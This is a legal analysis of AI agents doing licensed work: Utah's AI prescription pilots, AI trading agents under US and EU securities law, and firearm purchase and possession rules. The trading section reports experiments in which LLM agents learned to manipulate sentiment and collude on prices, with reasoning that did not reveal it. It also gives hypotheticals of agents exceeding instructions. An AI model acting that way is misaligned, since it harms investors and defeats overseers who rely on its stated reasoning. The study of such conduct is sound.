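The clause should matter less in phase 1. A physician who reviews and approves a renewal does more than serve as the named prescriber, so the Division could presumably still discipline her for a careless approval. But the clause gives physicians an odd incentive to stay uninvolved, since one who phones the man to ask about his stomach pain has dealt with a patient directly and loses the protection, while one who never looks at a file keeps it.

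The agreement leaves injured patients with every legal remedy they had before, including malpractice claims, and the state keeps its own claims other than the Division's. To win against the named physician, a patient must usually show that the physician owed him a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused his injury. The physician might argue that she never had a doctor–patient relationship with him. A prescription in her name is good evidence that she did, and if a court finds a duty, ignoring the file is unlikely to satisfy it.

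His claim against Doctronic is less certain. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company behind the AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic's terms of service also stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state called on the company to delete the malpractice waiver and stop applying the cap to renewals under the pilot. The office now reports that its agreements forbid such broad disclaimers and require companies to either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers AI.

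| Possible consequence | For the physician who is only named | For Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| State licensing enforcement | Waived | Waived for approved renewals while it keeps to the agreement |
| Malpractice or negligence claim | Survives, though she may deny owing a duty | Survives, under unsettled law |
| Criminal prosecution | Possible under any law the agreement doesn't waive | Possible under any law the agreement doesn't waive |
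| End of the pilot | Loses the waiver | Loses the waiver; the state may end the pilot at any time |

What remains mostly compensates people after an injury. Through discipline, a board can act on a dangerous habit before anyone gets hurt and can stop a careless doctor from treating others. That matters more when many patients are treated under one doctor's name. Adam Oskowitz, who cofounded Doctronic, hopes that automation will let doctors manage thousands more patients than they can today.

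A fair argument for the clause is that few physicians would put their names on renewals they weren't supposed to review if they could lose their license over any one of them, and that it would be harsh to punish them for following a plan the state had approved. But Section 15(D) doesn't distinguish individual renewals from things the physicians can actually do, such as approving the clinical protocol and acting on reports of errors. The state could have protected them for the renewals and still held them responsible for the rest.

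Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objects that clinicians remain subject to professional liability while AI companies try to avoid the equivalent. The objection is fairly sound for malpractice. But Utah has gone further than the group feared on professional discipline, releasing the clinician from it as well.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the April 20 letter. They argued that each refill requires a new clinical decision about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one can stay on unsuitable drugs for years. They also complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Doctronic had presented the pilot in its proposal as a chance for the board to learn and had promised to share the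 results with it.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the two agencies' directors replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. They reminded the members that the board's role is advisory, and added in a footnote that letters like the one the members had sent should result from public meetings.

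The point about review was a good answer as things stood in April, but the board was worried about renewals that no clinician checks first, which make up phases 2 and 3. The state made a better case in its May memo by comparing the software with how people actually get refills. Covering doctors often work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. A Utah pharmacist may already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Requiring more of Doctronic would hold it to a standard that many humans don't meet.

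The office conceded that this comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Missing records also matter most in long-term illness, which is Doctronic's market. The memo omits another difference, which is that a doctor who approves renewals carelessly is breaking a standard her board can enforce, whereas the pilot makes renewal without individual review the approved procedure.

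The board got some of what it wanted. The state set up a working group with it, removed flecainide, and proposed extra screening for blood thinners and steroids after public comments from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. Other critics still oppose the later phases. Writing for the American College of Physicians, Carney and Tipton urged the board to resist any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. This condition seems reasonable, and the state's outside evaluation could provide that evidence if the evaluators see enough cases.

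### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has since approved more pilots, including Legion Health's, which covers maintenance psychiatric drugs such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, it has the same arrangement as Doctronic's, in which the state waives some licensing enforcement and patients keep their legal remedies. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reported that the state added three more pilots in October 2026, for acne treatment, refills and pelvic floor therapy.

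Nolla Health's acne pilot is the biggest legal step because its software writes the first prescription. The software diagnoses the patient and chooses the drug, whereas in a renewal a human has already done both. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

To compensate, the state chose acne, a condition where mistakes are seldom serious, and limited Nolla to prescribing creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. Nolla can't prescribe any oral drugs, including isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes severe birth defects. The software must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

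Nolla's review stages, set out in the FAQ, are also stricter than Doctronic's. In stage 1, two independent Utah physicians must approve every prescription before it goes out. In stage 2, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they go out. Nolla can apply for stage 2 only if physicians agree with the software at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the software has missed no mandatory exclusions. In stage 3, physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month and every reported adverse event. A severe adverse event at any stage returns the system to full human review.

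Doctronic's agreement listed the rates it would measure but set no passing score for them. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate on recommended renewals would have failed Nolla's test, although the two tasks differ. A published threshold lets outsiders check whether a company has qualified for the next stage. Neither design settles who is responsible, because in the later stages a physician's name still goes on prescriptions she may not see before the patient uses the drug.

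### The FDA and Congress

The physician's name also matters under federal law, which lets pharmacists dispense only on a licensed practitioner's order. Utah can't change that, so each prescription must trace back to a licensed human. Utah says physicians sign and approve every refill "either directly or through the protocol" they set for the AI. This has some support in the way clinics let nurses renew prescriptions under protocols. But Utah can't easily treat the same physician as the real prescriber for federal purposes and as the prescriber in name only for state discipline.

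The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could also intervene, because it regulates software that works as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. Doctronic could at least invoke this exemption in phase 1, when a physician reviews each renewal, but doing so would be much harder in phase 3, when the software's decision usually goes straight to the pharmacy. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) described the program as prescribing "without physician involvement", which fits phase 3 better than the current phase.

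Doctronic regards its software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives wouldn't tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for permission. An FDA spokesperson confirmed that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots, but stressed its commitment to innovation. The Philadelphia Inquirer called this approach hands-off. So for now, the main restraint on these systems is a contract with a state office that must also encourage innovation.

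Congress could settle whether an AI system counts as a prescriber. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, introduced by Representative David Schweikert of Arizona, would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA approves, clears or authorizes it. The bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

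The FDA requirement would improve on Utah's arrangement, since a federal agency would have to examine the product before patients relied on it. But the bill doesn't specify who would be responsible for a bad prescription. Today there is at least a named human who could be held responsible, and under the bill there might be none. The bill also wouldn't allow AI to prescribe controlled drugs, because it leaves the DEA's registration and signing rules unchanged.

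### Other states

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many such bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale. The institute's health policy director attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears, but Utah acted on its board's specific warnings about blood thinners. The law firm Hooper Lundy expects that similar disputes between agencies could arise in Arizona, Delaware and Texas.

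Utah's office was considering about 40 more proposals when it presented its plans to the medical board. It asked the board to help assess several long-term approaches, including AI that works under a physician's supervision, much as some physician assistants do, and a license for the AI itself. For the AI license, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the Division of Professional Licensing would police the system afterwards. The regulator could revoke the license, but that would cut off all of the system's patients on the same day, so a state with too few doctors might hesitate.

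## Trading securities and derivatives

The physician also asked her AI agent to sell some shares. Private investors in the United States need no license to trade with their own money, so not having one doesn't prevent her from using software to do it. Licensing matters once someone else is paid to take part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates trading in shares and bonds, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and many other derivatives. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body supervised by the SEC, writes and enforces rules for brokers.

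| Who trades | License or registration | Who normally bears a bad trade |
|---|---|---|
| A person whose AI agent trades her own money | None | She does |
| A company that sells an agent to choose trades for its customers | Often required, but regulators haven't said exactly when | The customer, unless the company broke a duty to her |
| A brokerage firm that trades by algorithm | Required for the firm and for the people who lead the design of its algorithms | The firm, when it trades its own money |

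### A customer and her own agent

Several brokers opened their systems to customers' AI agents in 2026. Robinhood, an online broker popular with small investors, did so in May, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed in June, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026). Charles Schwab began a small trial in October. Schwab keeps control of the login and doesn't let the AI model move clients' money, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

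Under Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a customer must open a separate account for her agent. The agent can see the balances, positions and order history of all her Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the separate account. The physician would therefore have to move her shares into that account before the agent could sell them. She can ask to approve each trade or let the agent act alone. Either way, Robinhood treats every investment decision as hers, and she must "assume all risk" for the agent's trades.

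In late September, Robinhood also began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers its own ready-made agents, which run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents they connected themselves. Agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day, a figure that probably includes data requests as well as trades.

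Suppose the physician asks to sell 50 shares and the agent sells 500. If the price rises by $3 before she notices, buying back the extra 450 shares costs her $1,350 more than she received for them, and she may owe tax on the sale. The buyer keeps the shares, since he had no way to know about her instruction. Exchanges can cancel trades made at prices far from the market price, but this trade was made at the market price.

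Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instructions with what her AI agent did, according to Wealth Professional's *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. The comparison could prove that the agent didn't follow her instructions, but it wouldn't oblige Robinhood to compensate her. She would have a better claim if she had set a limit in Robinhood's app and the app had let a larger order through, because Robinhood's own system would have failed. A limit she typed only to the agent gives her much less protection.

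In most bad trades, the agent will have followed its instructions. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) describes a Reddit user who had ChatGPT manage a portfolio of very small companies. The portfolio was at one point almost 30% ahead of the S&P 500 and later fell about 35% behind. An investor who authorized the strategy has no claim just because it lost money.

### Discretion over a customer's account

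A broker has discretion over an account when the broker decides what to buy or sell. FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* forbids a firm or its representative from using this power unless the customer has authorized "a stated individual or individuals" in writing and the firm has accepted the account in writing. The firm must not trade more than is reasonable given the customer's financial resources, though it has an incentive to do so when it earns money on every trade. A supervisor must also promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the accounts often. A broker doesn't need written authorization to choose only the time or price of an order the customer has already specified, as long as the broker acts that day.

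The rule covers brokers and their staff, so it doesn't apply when a customer connects an outside AI agent and delegates her decisions to it.

Robinhood's own agents are a harder case. If a customer types "Buy $200 of Ford stock", the software only carries out her order. But she can also tell it to look for opportunities overnight, and then software that Robinhood operates chooses the shares, the amount and the time. If that counts as Robinhood's discretion, the rule would require the customer to name an individual, and a program is not one. A supervisor would also have to approve every order. In the product's test version, an automation could run every minute, or 390 times in a normal trading day.

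Robinhood holds that hosting an agent isn't financial advice and compares following the agent's suggestions to asking the internet or a friend, though a friend doesn't usually place the order. Robinhood could argue more convincingly that another company's model makes the choices and that the customer selected the model, the strategy and the limits. That argument is strong when the customer writes detailed rules for when to buy and sell, but weak when the customer asks the agent to find something profitable.

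### When a provider must register

The Investment Advisers Act defines an investment adviser as anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Advisers must register with the SEC or a state unless an exemption applies, and they owe clients duties of care and loyalty. Automated services that choose a portfolio based on a client's questionnaire answers have registered as advisers for years.

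An AI company that charges a subscription and tells a customer which of her shares to sell seems to fit the definition of an investment adviser. It could argue that it sells a general assistant and isn't in the business of investment advice. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court excluded publishers of impersonal newsletters from the definition, but an agent that studies one customer's portfolio gives personal advice. Brokers are separately excluded if their advice is "solely incidental" to their brokerage business and earns them no special compensation. In 2019 the SEC said that unlimited discretion over an account doesn't qualify for this exclusion, which could matter for Robinhood's overnight strategies.

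A provider might also be a broker, meaning someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for the account of others. Debevoise thinks the developer or operator of an agent designed to place trades could be one, depending on what the software does. The SEC's staff addressed a similar question for cryptocurrency in April 2026. According to Alston & Bird's *When Is a Crypto Interface a Broker?* (2026), a trading interface may fall outside the definition if the user controls the terms of each transaction, even if the provider charges a fee each time. McDermott's *SEC staff issues statement on broker-dealer registration for crypto user interfaces* lists execution, order routing, discretion and custody as broker functions. The statement covers only crypto interfaces, but if the same test applied to shares, an agent that fills in an order form probably wouldn't make its provider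 a broker, while one that chose the shares would have discretion.

For futures and swaps, the equivalent of an investment adviser is a commodity trading advisor, who must generally register with the CFTC. One exemption covers advisors who neither direct clients' accounts nor tailor advice to clients' circumstances. A program that sends every subscriber the same signals about wheat prices could qualify, but an agent that trades a customer's account could not. Another exemption covers people who advised at most 15 clients in the past year and don't present themselves to the public as advisors, so a company with a mass-market product couldn't use it.

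Registration matters to the customer partly because it gives her someone to sue who owes her duties. If an adviser should have registered and didn't, federal law may let her cancel the contract and recover her fees, but the Supreme Court held in 1979 that this remedy doesn't cover investment losses. She would need another claim, such as fraud, for those. FINRA's *Know the Risks of Auto-Trading Services Offered by Unregistered Entities* urges investors to check that a service is registered and to be wary of giving it their brokerage passwords.

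In June 2026, seven House Democrats, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), sent the SEC 13 questions about AI trading agents. They asked when an agent or its developer must register, and whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces her broker's duties. They also urged the agency to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which the SEC had withdrawn in 2025. They requested answers by July 31, but the blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply as of August 13.

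Robinhood's customer agreement can make the physician responsible for her trading losses, but it can't override a law that requires Robinhood or the AI provider to register. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, expects the SEC to decide case by case who counts as the adviser, perhaps with years of litigation.

### Firms that trade by algorithm

Algorithms have placed most US stock orders for years, and the rules for the firms behind them are much more developed. Under the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010, a broker that can send orders directly to an exchange must check them automatically first. The controls must:

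- stop orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit
- reject orders whose price or size is out of range, or that appear to be duplicates
- block orders that break regulatory requirements, such as trading in a security the customer may not trade
- limit access to people and accounts that the broker has approved

The broker must generally control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The checks apply to customers' orders as well as the firm's own, so an AI agent's order has to pass some broker's controls before it reaches an exchange. But the rule mainly protects the broker and the market from very large errors, and an order to sell 500 shares instead of 50 would look normal.

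FINRA also regulates the people who build the algorithms, while most of the licenses in the earlier sections cover whoever performs the act. Since January 2017, anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares must register as a securities trader and pass an exam, and so must whoever supervises that work day to day. A junior programmer on the team usually doesn't need to register.

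The requirement applies only to people associated with FINRA members, so it doesn't cover engineers at an AI company who train a model that a broker later uses to trade. FINRA's guidance also exempts staff who only monitor an algorithm that the firm bought ready-made and didn't significantly change. A firm could therefore buy an AI trading agent that no registered trader designed. If the firm's own staff write the agent's standing instructions and decide which data and orders it can use, the lead designer should probably register, because those choices shape the strategy much as code does.

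FINRA has said little about that question, but it has discussed AI agents repeatedly. Its December 2025 report was the first of its annual reports to cover their risks, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In January 2026, FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* described "Trade Execution Agents", which devise strategies and carry out transactions with varying human oversight. Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026) notes that FINRA listed agents acting beyond their intended scope and authority among the risks. None of this changed the law, and FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) stresses that existing rules apply to any technology.

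FINRA's latest annual report, published on December 7, 2026, is more specific. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that a quarter of member firms have told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA suggests that firms give AI agents narrow access that excludes trading and payment systems, keep detailed logs, and decide who has authority to shut an agent down. Firms can't follow the advice about trading systems for an agent whose job is to trade, though it makes sense for one that summarizes research.

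### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a software error cost Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock brokers, more than $460 million. The SEC described the incident in a 2013 order.

Knight was updating the program that divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the update reused the signal that had once turned that function on. The function was supposed to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that tracked them. When the market opened, the server received ordinary customer orders and kept sending new orders to fill them.

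In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. This left Knight with unwanted purchases of about $3.5 billion and short positions of about $3.15 billion. It lost an average of roughly $10 million a minute. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to malfunction like the eighth.

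The crucial control Knight lacked was an automatic limit on its total exposure. The unwanted positions went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't linked that limit to anything that could block new orders. It relied instead on staff watching a screen that showed positions after the trades. Knight also had no check that compared the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. Either control could have stopped the trading early. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

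Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its losses, in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule. The SEC charged the firm but no individuals. After this case, it is hard to rely on a person to watch an AI agent and intervene when something goes wrong, especially since Robinhood warns customers that agents may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

### The European Union's rules

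The EU regulates algorithmic trading more directly. Under MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must notify its national regulator and the exchanges it uses. The firm must also test its algorithms, limit the price, size and number of their orders, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. A private person who trades through an ordinary online broker needs no authorization, but high-frequency traders need it even when they trade only their own money.

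The definition covers any program that sets an order's details with little or no human intervention, so a firm's AI agent can easily qualify. In February 2026, the EU's securities regulator issued a supervisory briefing on "AI-based algorithmic trading systems". Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* calls the briefing the clearest guidance in the EU so far, but says regulators haven't fully addressed trading by agents.

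### *United States v. Coscia*

Market manipulation is harder to handle than error because, under US law, it usually depends on the trader's intent. Placing a large order and canceling it a second later can be legal, since prices change and traders change their minds. It is a crime called spoofing if the trader already planned to cancel the order when placing it.

In 2011 Michael Coscia used a program to trick other traders in markets for gold, copper, oil and other commodities. To buy copper cheaply, for example, the program would place a small order to buy just below the market price, then several large orders to sell. Other traders would think many people were selling and lower their prices until someone filled his small order. The program would then cancel the large orders, often within a fraction of a second, and do the reverse to sell the copper at a higher price. Coscia made about $1.4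 million in roughly ten weeks.

A jury convicted Coscia of fraud and spoofing in 2015, and he received a three-year prison sentence. His lawyers argued that his orders were genuine because anyone could have accepted them while they were open, and that other fast traders also cancel most of their orders. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld the conviction in 2017 because there was strong evidence of his intent. On one exchange, other traders filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. The software canceled the orders because a human had specified that it should. The most damaging evidence was the programmer's testimony that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy".

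### An agent told only to make money

Suppose instead that a man tells his AI agent to make as much money as it can trading copper futures, and it discovers the same strategy by trial and error. Its orders could be identical to Coscia's, but nobody told it to place decoy orders. LexBlog points out that the ban on spoofing and the rules against manipulation all apply only if someone had the required state of mind. CFTC staff reminded firms in a December 2024 letter that existing law applies when they use AI, but didn't explain how to establish intent.

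Prosecutors have a reasonable case against the man if he reads the agent's log, sees what it is doing and lets it continue, but probably not if he never looks. Ignoring repeated warnings from his broker might be enough under the CFTC's broader rule against fraud and manipulation, which requires only recklessness, but the CFTC has said that spoofing requires more. Looking to the programmer, as the court did in the Singapore trading-software case, wouldn't help because the model's engineers didn't choose the strategy. Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks whether the law could replace intent with something else when no person is behind a financial crime.

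Robinhood has tried to deal with the problem by contract. Its *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the agent before release, makes the user responsible for spoofing and other manipulation by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". Such a clause can make the user reimburse Robinhood, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

Brokers are easier to hold responsible than private individuals because they have duties that don't depend on intent. FINRA can discipline a firm for supervising its trading badly, and the CFTC can bring a similar case against the firms it registers. A private individual has no such duty to supervise, but his broker can still stop the trading by closing his account, without anyone having to decide whether he broke the law.

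EU law avoids much of the difficulty because its Market Abuse Regulation defines manipulation largely by its effects. Manipulation includes placing orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. A regulator can therefore fine a trader without proving intent, though criminal punishment generally still requires it. This approach suits AI agents better, but it may deter some honest trading because traders can't always predict how others will interpret their orders.

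### Experiments on manipulation and collusion

AI agents told only to make a profit can learn to manipulate, at least in simulations. David Byrd's *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) tested a trading agent that learned by trial and error in a simulated stock market. The agent could use a language model to post on a social media feed that other traders saw, and it learned to increase its profit by adjusting the tone of its posts. This resembles a "pump and dump", in which someone talks up shares he owns and then sells them, though nobody had told the agent to mislead anyone. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security risks in commerce by AI agents, also cites evidence that trading systems can drift toward manipulation when their stated goal is profit.

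Other experiments concern collusion, in which competitors keep prices favorable to themselves instead of competing. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) used language models as sellers in a simulated market where buyers and sellers could post offers at any time, as on a stock exchange. The experimenters varied whether the sellers could message one another. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the sellers colluded much more when they could communicate, more when an authority figure pressured them, and less under regulatory oversight.

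Agents don't always need to communicate to limit competition. In another experiment that the survey covers, pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to cooperate. Small changes in the wording of their instructions raised or lowered those prices. The economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found something similar with simpler programs that traded a simulated security. The programs never communicated, but each learned to trade less aggressively on its information, which raised profits for all of them. Some did this by punishing any program that traded more. In other settings, the programs shared a flaw in how they learned and gave up too soon on aggressive strategies after a bad result.

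These studies show that collusion can arise without a human plan, but they are weaker evidence that it would arise in real stock markets. A few sellers who meet the same rivals in every round can learn to cooperate much more easily than thousands of anonymous traders, any of whom can profit by offering a better price. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that few studies have observed agents trading together in a live market. Collusion is more plausible in thinly traded securities, or if millions of customers use agents built on the same few models. Even without colluding, such agents could all sell at once because they react alike to the same news.

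Reading the agents' written reasoning won't reliably reveal collusion either. In one experiment, the most collusive model wrote that it intended to cooperate, but the model whose written reasoning best matched its behavior also kept prices above the competitive level. A regulator would have to compare orders from many firms, since no single firm's records show the whole pattern.

Even then, there may be no offense, because US antitrust law bans agreements to fix prices, and competitors who independently learn to avoid undercutting one another generally haven't made one. This defense is weaker if the agents exchange messages about prices, because a court could treat the messages as evidence of an agreement. The court would still have to decide whether to attribute the agreement to the people whose money the agents were trading.

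## Owning, carrying and using firearms

The physician may lawfully own the rifle she told her AI agent to take delivery of. US law has separate rules for buying, possessing, carrying and firing a gun, and they limit delegation differently. Software can handle most of the steps in buying one, but the physician normally has to complete the purchase herself at a dealer's counter.

### Buying

Federal law bars some people from having guns, including people with felony convictions and users of illegal drugs. Congress relies mainly on licensed dealers to enforce this. A buyer must normally come to the dealer's premises and show photo identification. She also completes Form 4473, issued by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), and certifies that no disqualifying condition applies to her. The dealer then runs her name through a national background-check system. He keeps the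 form so that police who find the gun at a crime scene can trace it to her.

The buyer must also declare on the form that she is the "actual transferee/buyer". Someone who makes this declaration while buying the gun on another person's behalf is a straw purchaser. The leading decision on straw purchases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Abramski v. United States* (2014). Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, offered to buy a Glock handgun for his uncle, Angel Alvarez, because he thought his old police identification would get him a discount. Alvarez sent him a $400 check. Abramski declared that he was the actual buyer, passed the background check and later transferred the gun to Alvarez. Both men could lawfully own it. Federal agents found Alvarez's receipt when they searched Abramski's home while investigating a different crime. Abramski pleaded guilty to making false statements but kept his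 right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced him to five years' probation.

The Supreme Court upheld Abramski's convictions by five votes to four. One of the charges required a false statement that was material to the lawfulness of the sale, so the justices had to decide whether the dealer had sold the gun to Abramski or to Alvarez. Abramski argued that only the person at the counter mattered. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that dealers would then check the wrong person, and that anyone could avoid a background check by hiring a deliveryman. It didn't matter that Alvarez would have passed the check, because Congress left that for dealers to determine using the database, and because police can't trace a gun if the records name only a go-between.

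Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, wrote that if a father gave his son $10 to pick up milk and eggs, nobody would say that the store sold them to the father. He also noted that the government lets people buy guns as gifts or raffle prizes without any check on the recipient. This is a real weakness in the majority's reasoning, since a raffle winner ends up with a gun just as Alvarez did. But Abramski was spending Alvarez's money on Alvarez's orders, which a gift giver or raffle organizer does not do for the recipient.

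The government argued from agency law, which the majority did not mention in reaching the same result. That result reverses the usual effect of attribution. When a human assistant buys a printer for the physician, the purchase counts as hers and so binds her. When he buys a rifle for her from a dealer, the purchase also counts as hers, but this makes it unlawful, because she never appeared at the counter.

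Congress made it a separate crime in 2022 to buy a gun for someone the buyer knows, or has reason to believe, is legally barred from having one. The crime carries up to 15 years in prison. ATF (2023) then added a question to the form about whether the buyer intends to pass the gun on to such a person.

### The rifle errand

The physician's AI agent can compare rifles, choose one and pay for it online. The seller would usually ship the rifle to a dealer near her. This doesn't make anyone a straw purchaser, as long as she goes to that dealer and he checks her identity and background.

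She also has to complete the form herself. According to ATF, a dealer can't comply with the law if someone "other than the actual transferee" completes it. The form's instructions make an exception for buyers who can't read or write, and let another person write down their answers in front of two witnesses. An agent that filled in her address in advance would do little harm if she checked it. Her answers about drug use and criminal convictions are more serious, because the threat of punishment deters false answers only if she knows what she is certifying.

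The agent might instead hire a courier through an app to collect the rifle. If the courier tells the dealer that he is the actual buyer, he commits the same crime as Abramski. The physician could be guilty of helping him if she knew the plan. If the agent arranged the pickup without telling her, prosecutors would struggle to prove that she intended any crime, and the courier would probably face the charge alone.

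Federal law lets a few buyers purchase a gun from home, mainly people whose state has already verified that they may own one. The buyer sends the dealer a sworn statement, and the dealer notifies the chief law enforcement officer where the buyer lives. This exception may grow. In May 2026, ATF (2026) proposed changes to its rules on Form 4473. American Rifleman's *ATF Proposes Changes to Form 4473* describes a related proposal that would let dealers ship guns to the homes of in-state buyers after a strict identity check. The background check would remain mandatory. Under such a rule, an AI agent could handle nearly the whole purchase, so the quality of the identity check would matter much more. An agent with a scan of the physician's driver's license could pass a check that only required her to upload it.

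Congress left private gun sales largely unregulated, although some states require background checks for them. A private seller breaks the federal rule against selling to people barred from having guns only if he knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, that the buyer is one of them. If his AI agent answers buyers' messages, a buyer could mention a felony conviction and the seller might never read it. A court would then have to decide whether a message in his account gave him reasonable cause.

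### Possessing

A man with a felony conviction can illegally possess a gun without touching it. Under the doctrine of constructive possession, a person possesses an object if he has the power and the intention to control it, directly or through others. In *Henderson v. United States* (2015), a man surrendered his guns while on bail and, after his felony conviction, asked the FBI to transfer them to a friend. The Supreme Court held that a court could approve a transfer only if the recipient wouldn't let him use the guns or direct how others used them.

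Suppose a man with a felony conviction has an AI agent that can open a safe with a rifle inside. If he set up the agent to open the safe when he asks, he possesses the rifle, just as he would if he carried the key. He would also possess a mounted gun if his agent could aim and fire it. The *Henderson* test covers directing a gun's use as well as holding it, and he can still change the agent's instructions or switch it off, even if he argues that the agent makes all the decisions.

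His position is less clear if the rifle belongs to his wife and his agent controls every lock in the house, including the one on the safe. He could have the agent open the safe, but he may not intend to. Prosecutors would look for evidence of intent, such as a request to the agent to open the safe while she was out. She could protect him by removing the safe from the agent's control. The law punishes only knowing possession, so if his agent bought the contents of a storage unit at auction and one of the boxes held a pistol, he would not be guilty until he learned about it and kept it.

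A security company might instead own the mounted gun and run it with a system that does not accept his commands. He would have no more control over the gun than a shopkeeper has over the pistol of a guard who answers only to the guard company. In all these cases, the answer depends mostly on who can give the system orders. Software may make that easier to prove because, unlike a physical key, it can keep a log of who had permission to open a safe and when they used it.

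### Carrying

More than half the states let eligible adults carry a handgun in public without a permit. The others require one, and applicants may need to give fingerprints, pass a background check and take a training course. Like a medical license, a carry permit covers only the person who qualified for it. A shop owner with a permit can hire an armed guard, but the guard must also be eligible to carry a gun and often needs his own guard license, and software can't apply for a carry permit or a guard license.

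These laws would be hard to apply to a robot that carries its owner's pistol, because many of them define carrying as having a gun on or about one's person. The Supreme Court read the word more broadly in *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), a case about a federal law on guns and drug crimes. It held that a person carries a gun if he knowingly transports it in a vehicle and accompanies it, even if it is in a locked glove compartment. By that reasoning, the physician might be carrying her pistol if she walked beside the robot that held it. If she sent the robot to the pharmacy alone, she would still possess the pistol, but her permit almost certainly wouldn't cover the trip. The permit holder's presence also matters in practice, because a police officer can stop her, ask for her permit and judge whether she is drunk or angry.

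### Firing

A person may generally use deadly force in self-defense if she reasonably believes that she faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury and that the force is necessary. Courts judge her belief by what she knew at the time, so she may still have a full defense if she shoots a robber whose gun turns out to be a toy. A person who sets up a gun to fire by itself has formed no belief about the person it hits.

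Judges dealt with this problem long before AI, in cases about spring guns, which fire when an intruder sets them off. In 1820 English judges held that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood couldn't sue after one shot him. The public protested, and in 1827 Parliament made it a crime to set them, except inside a home at night.

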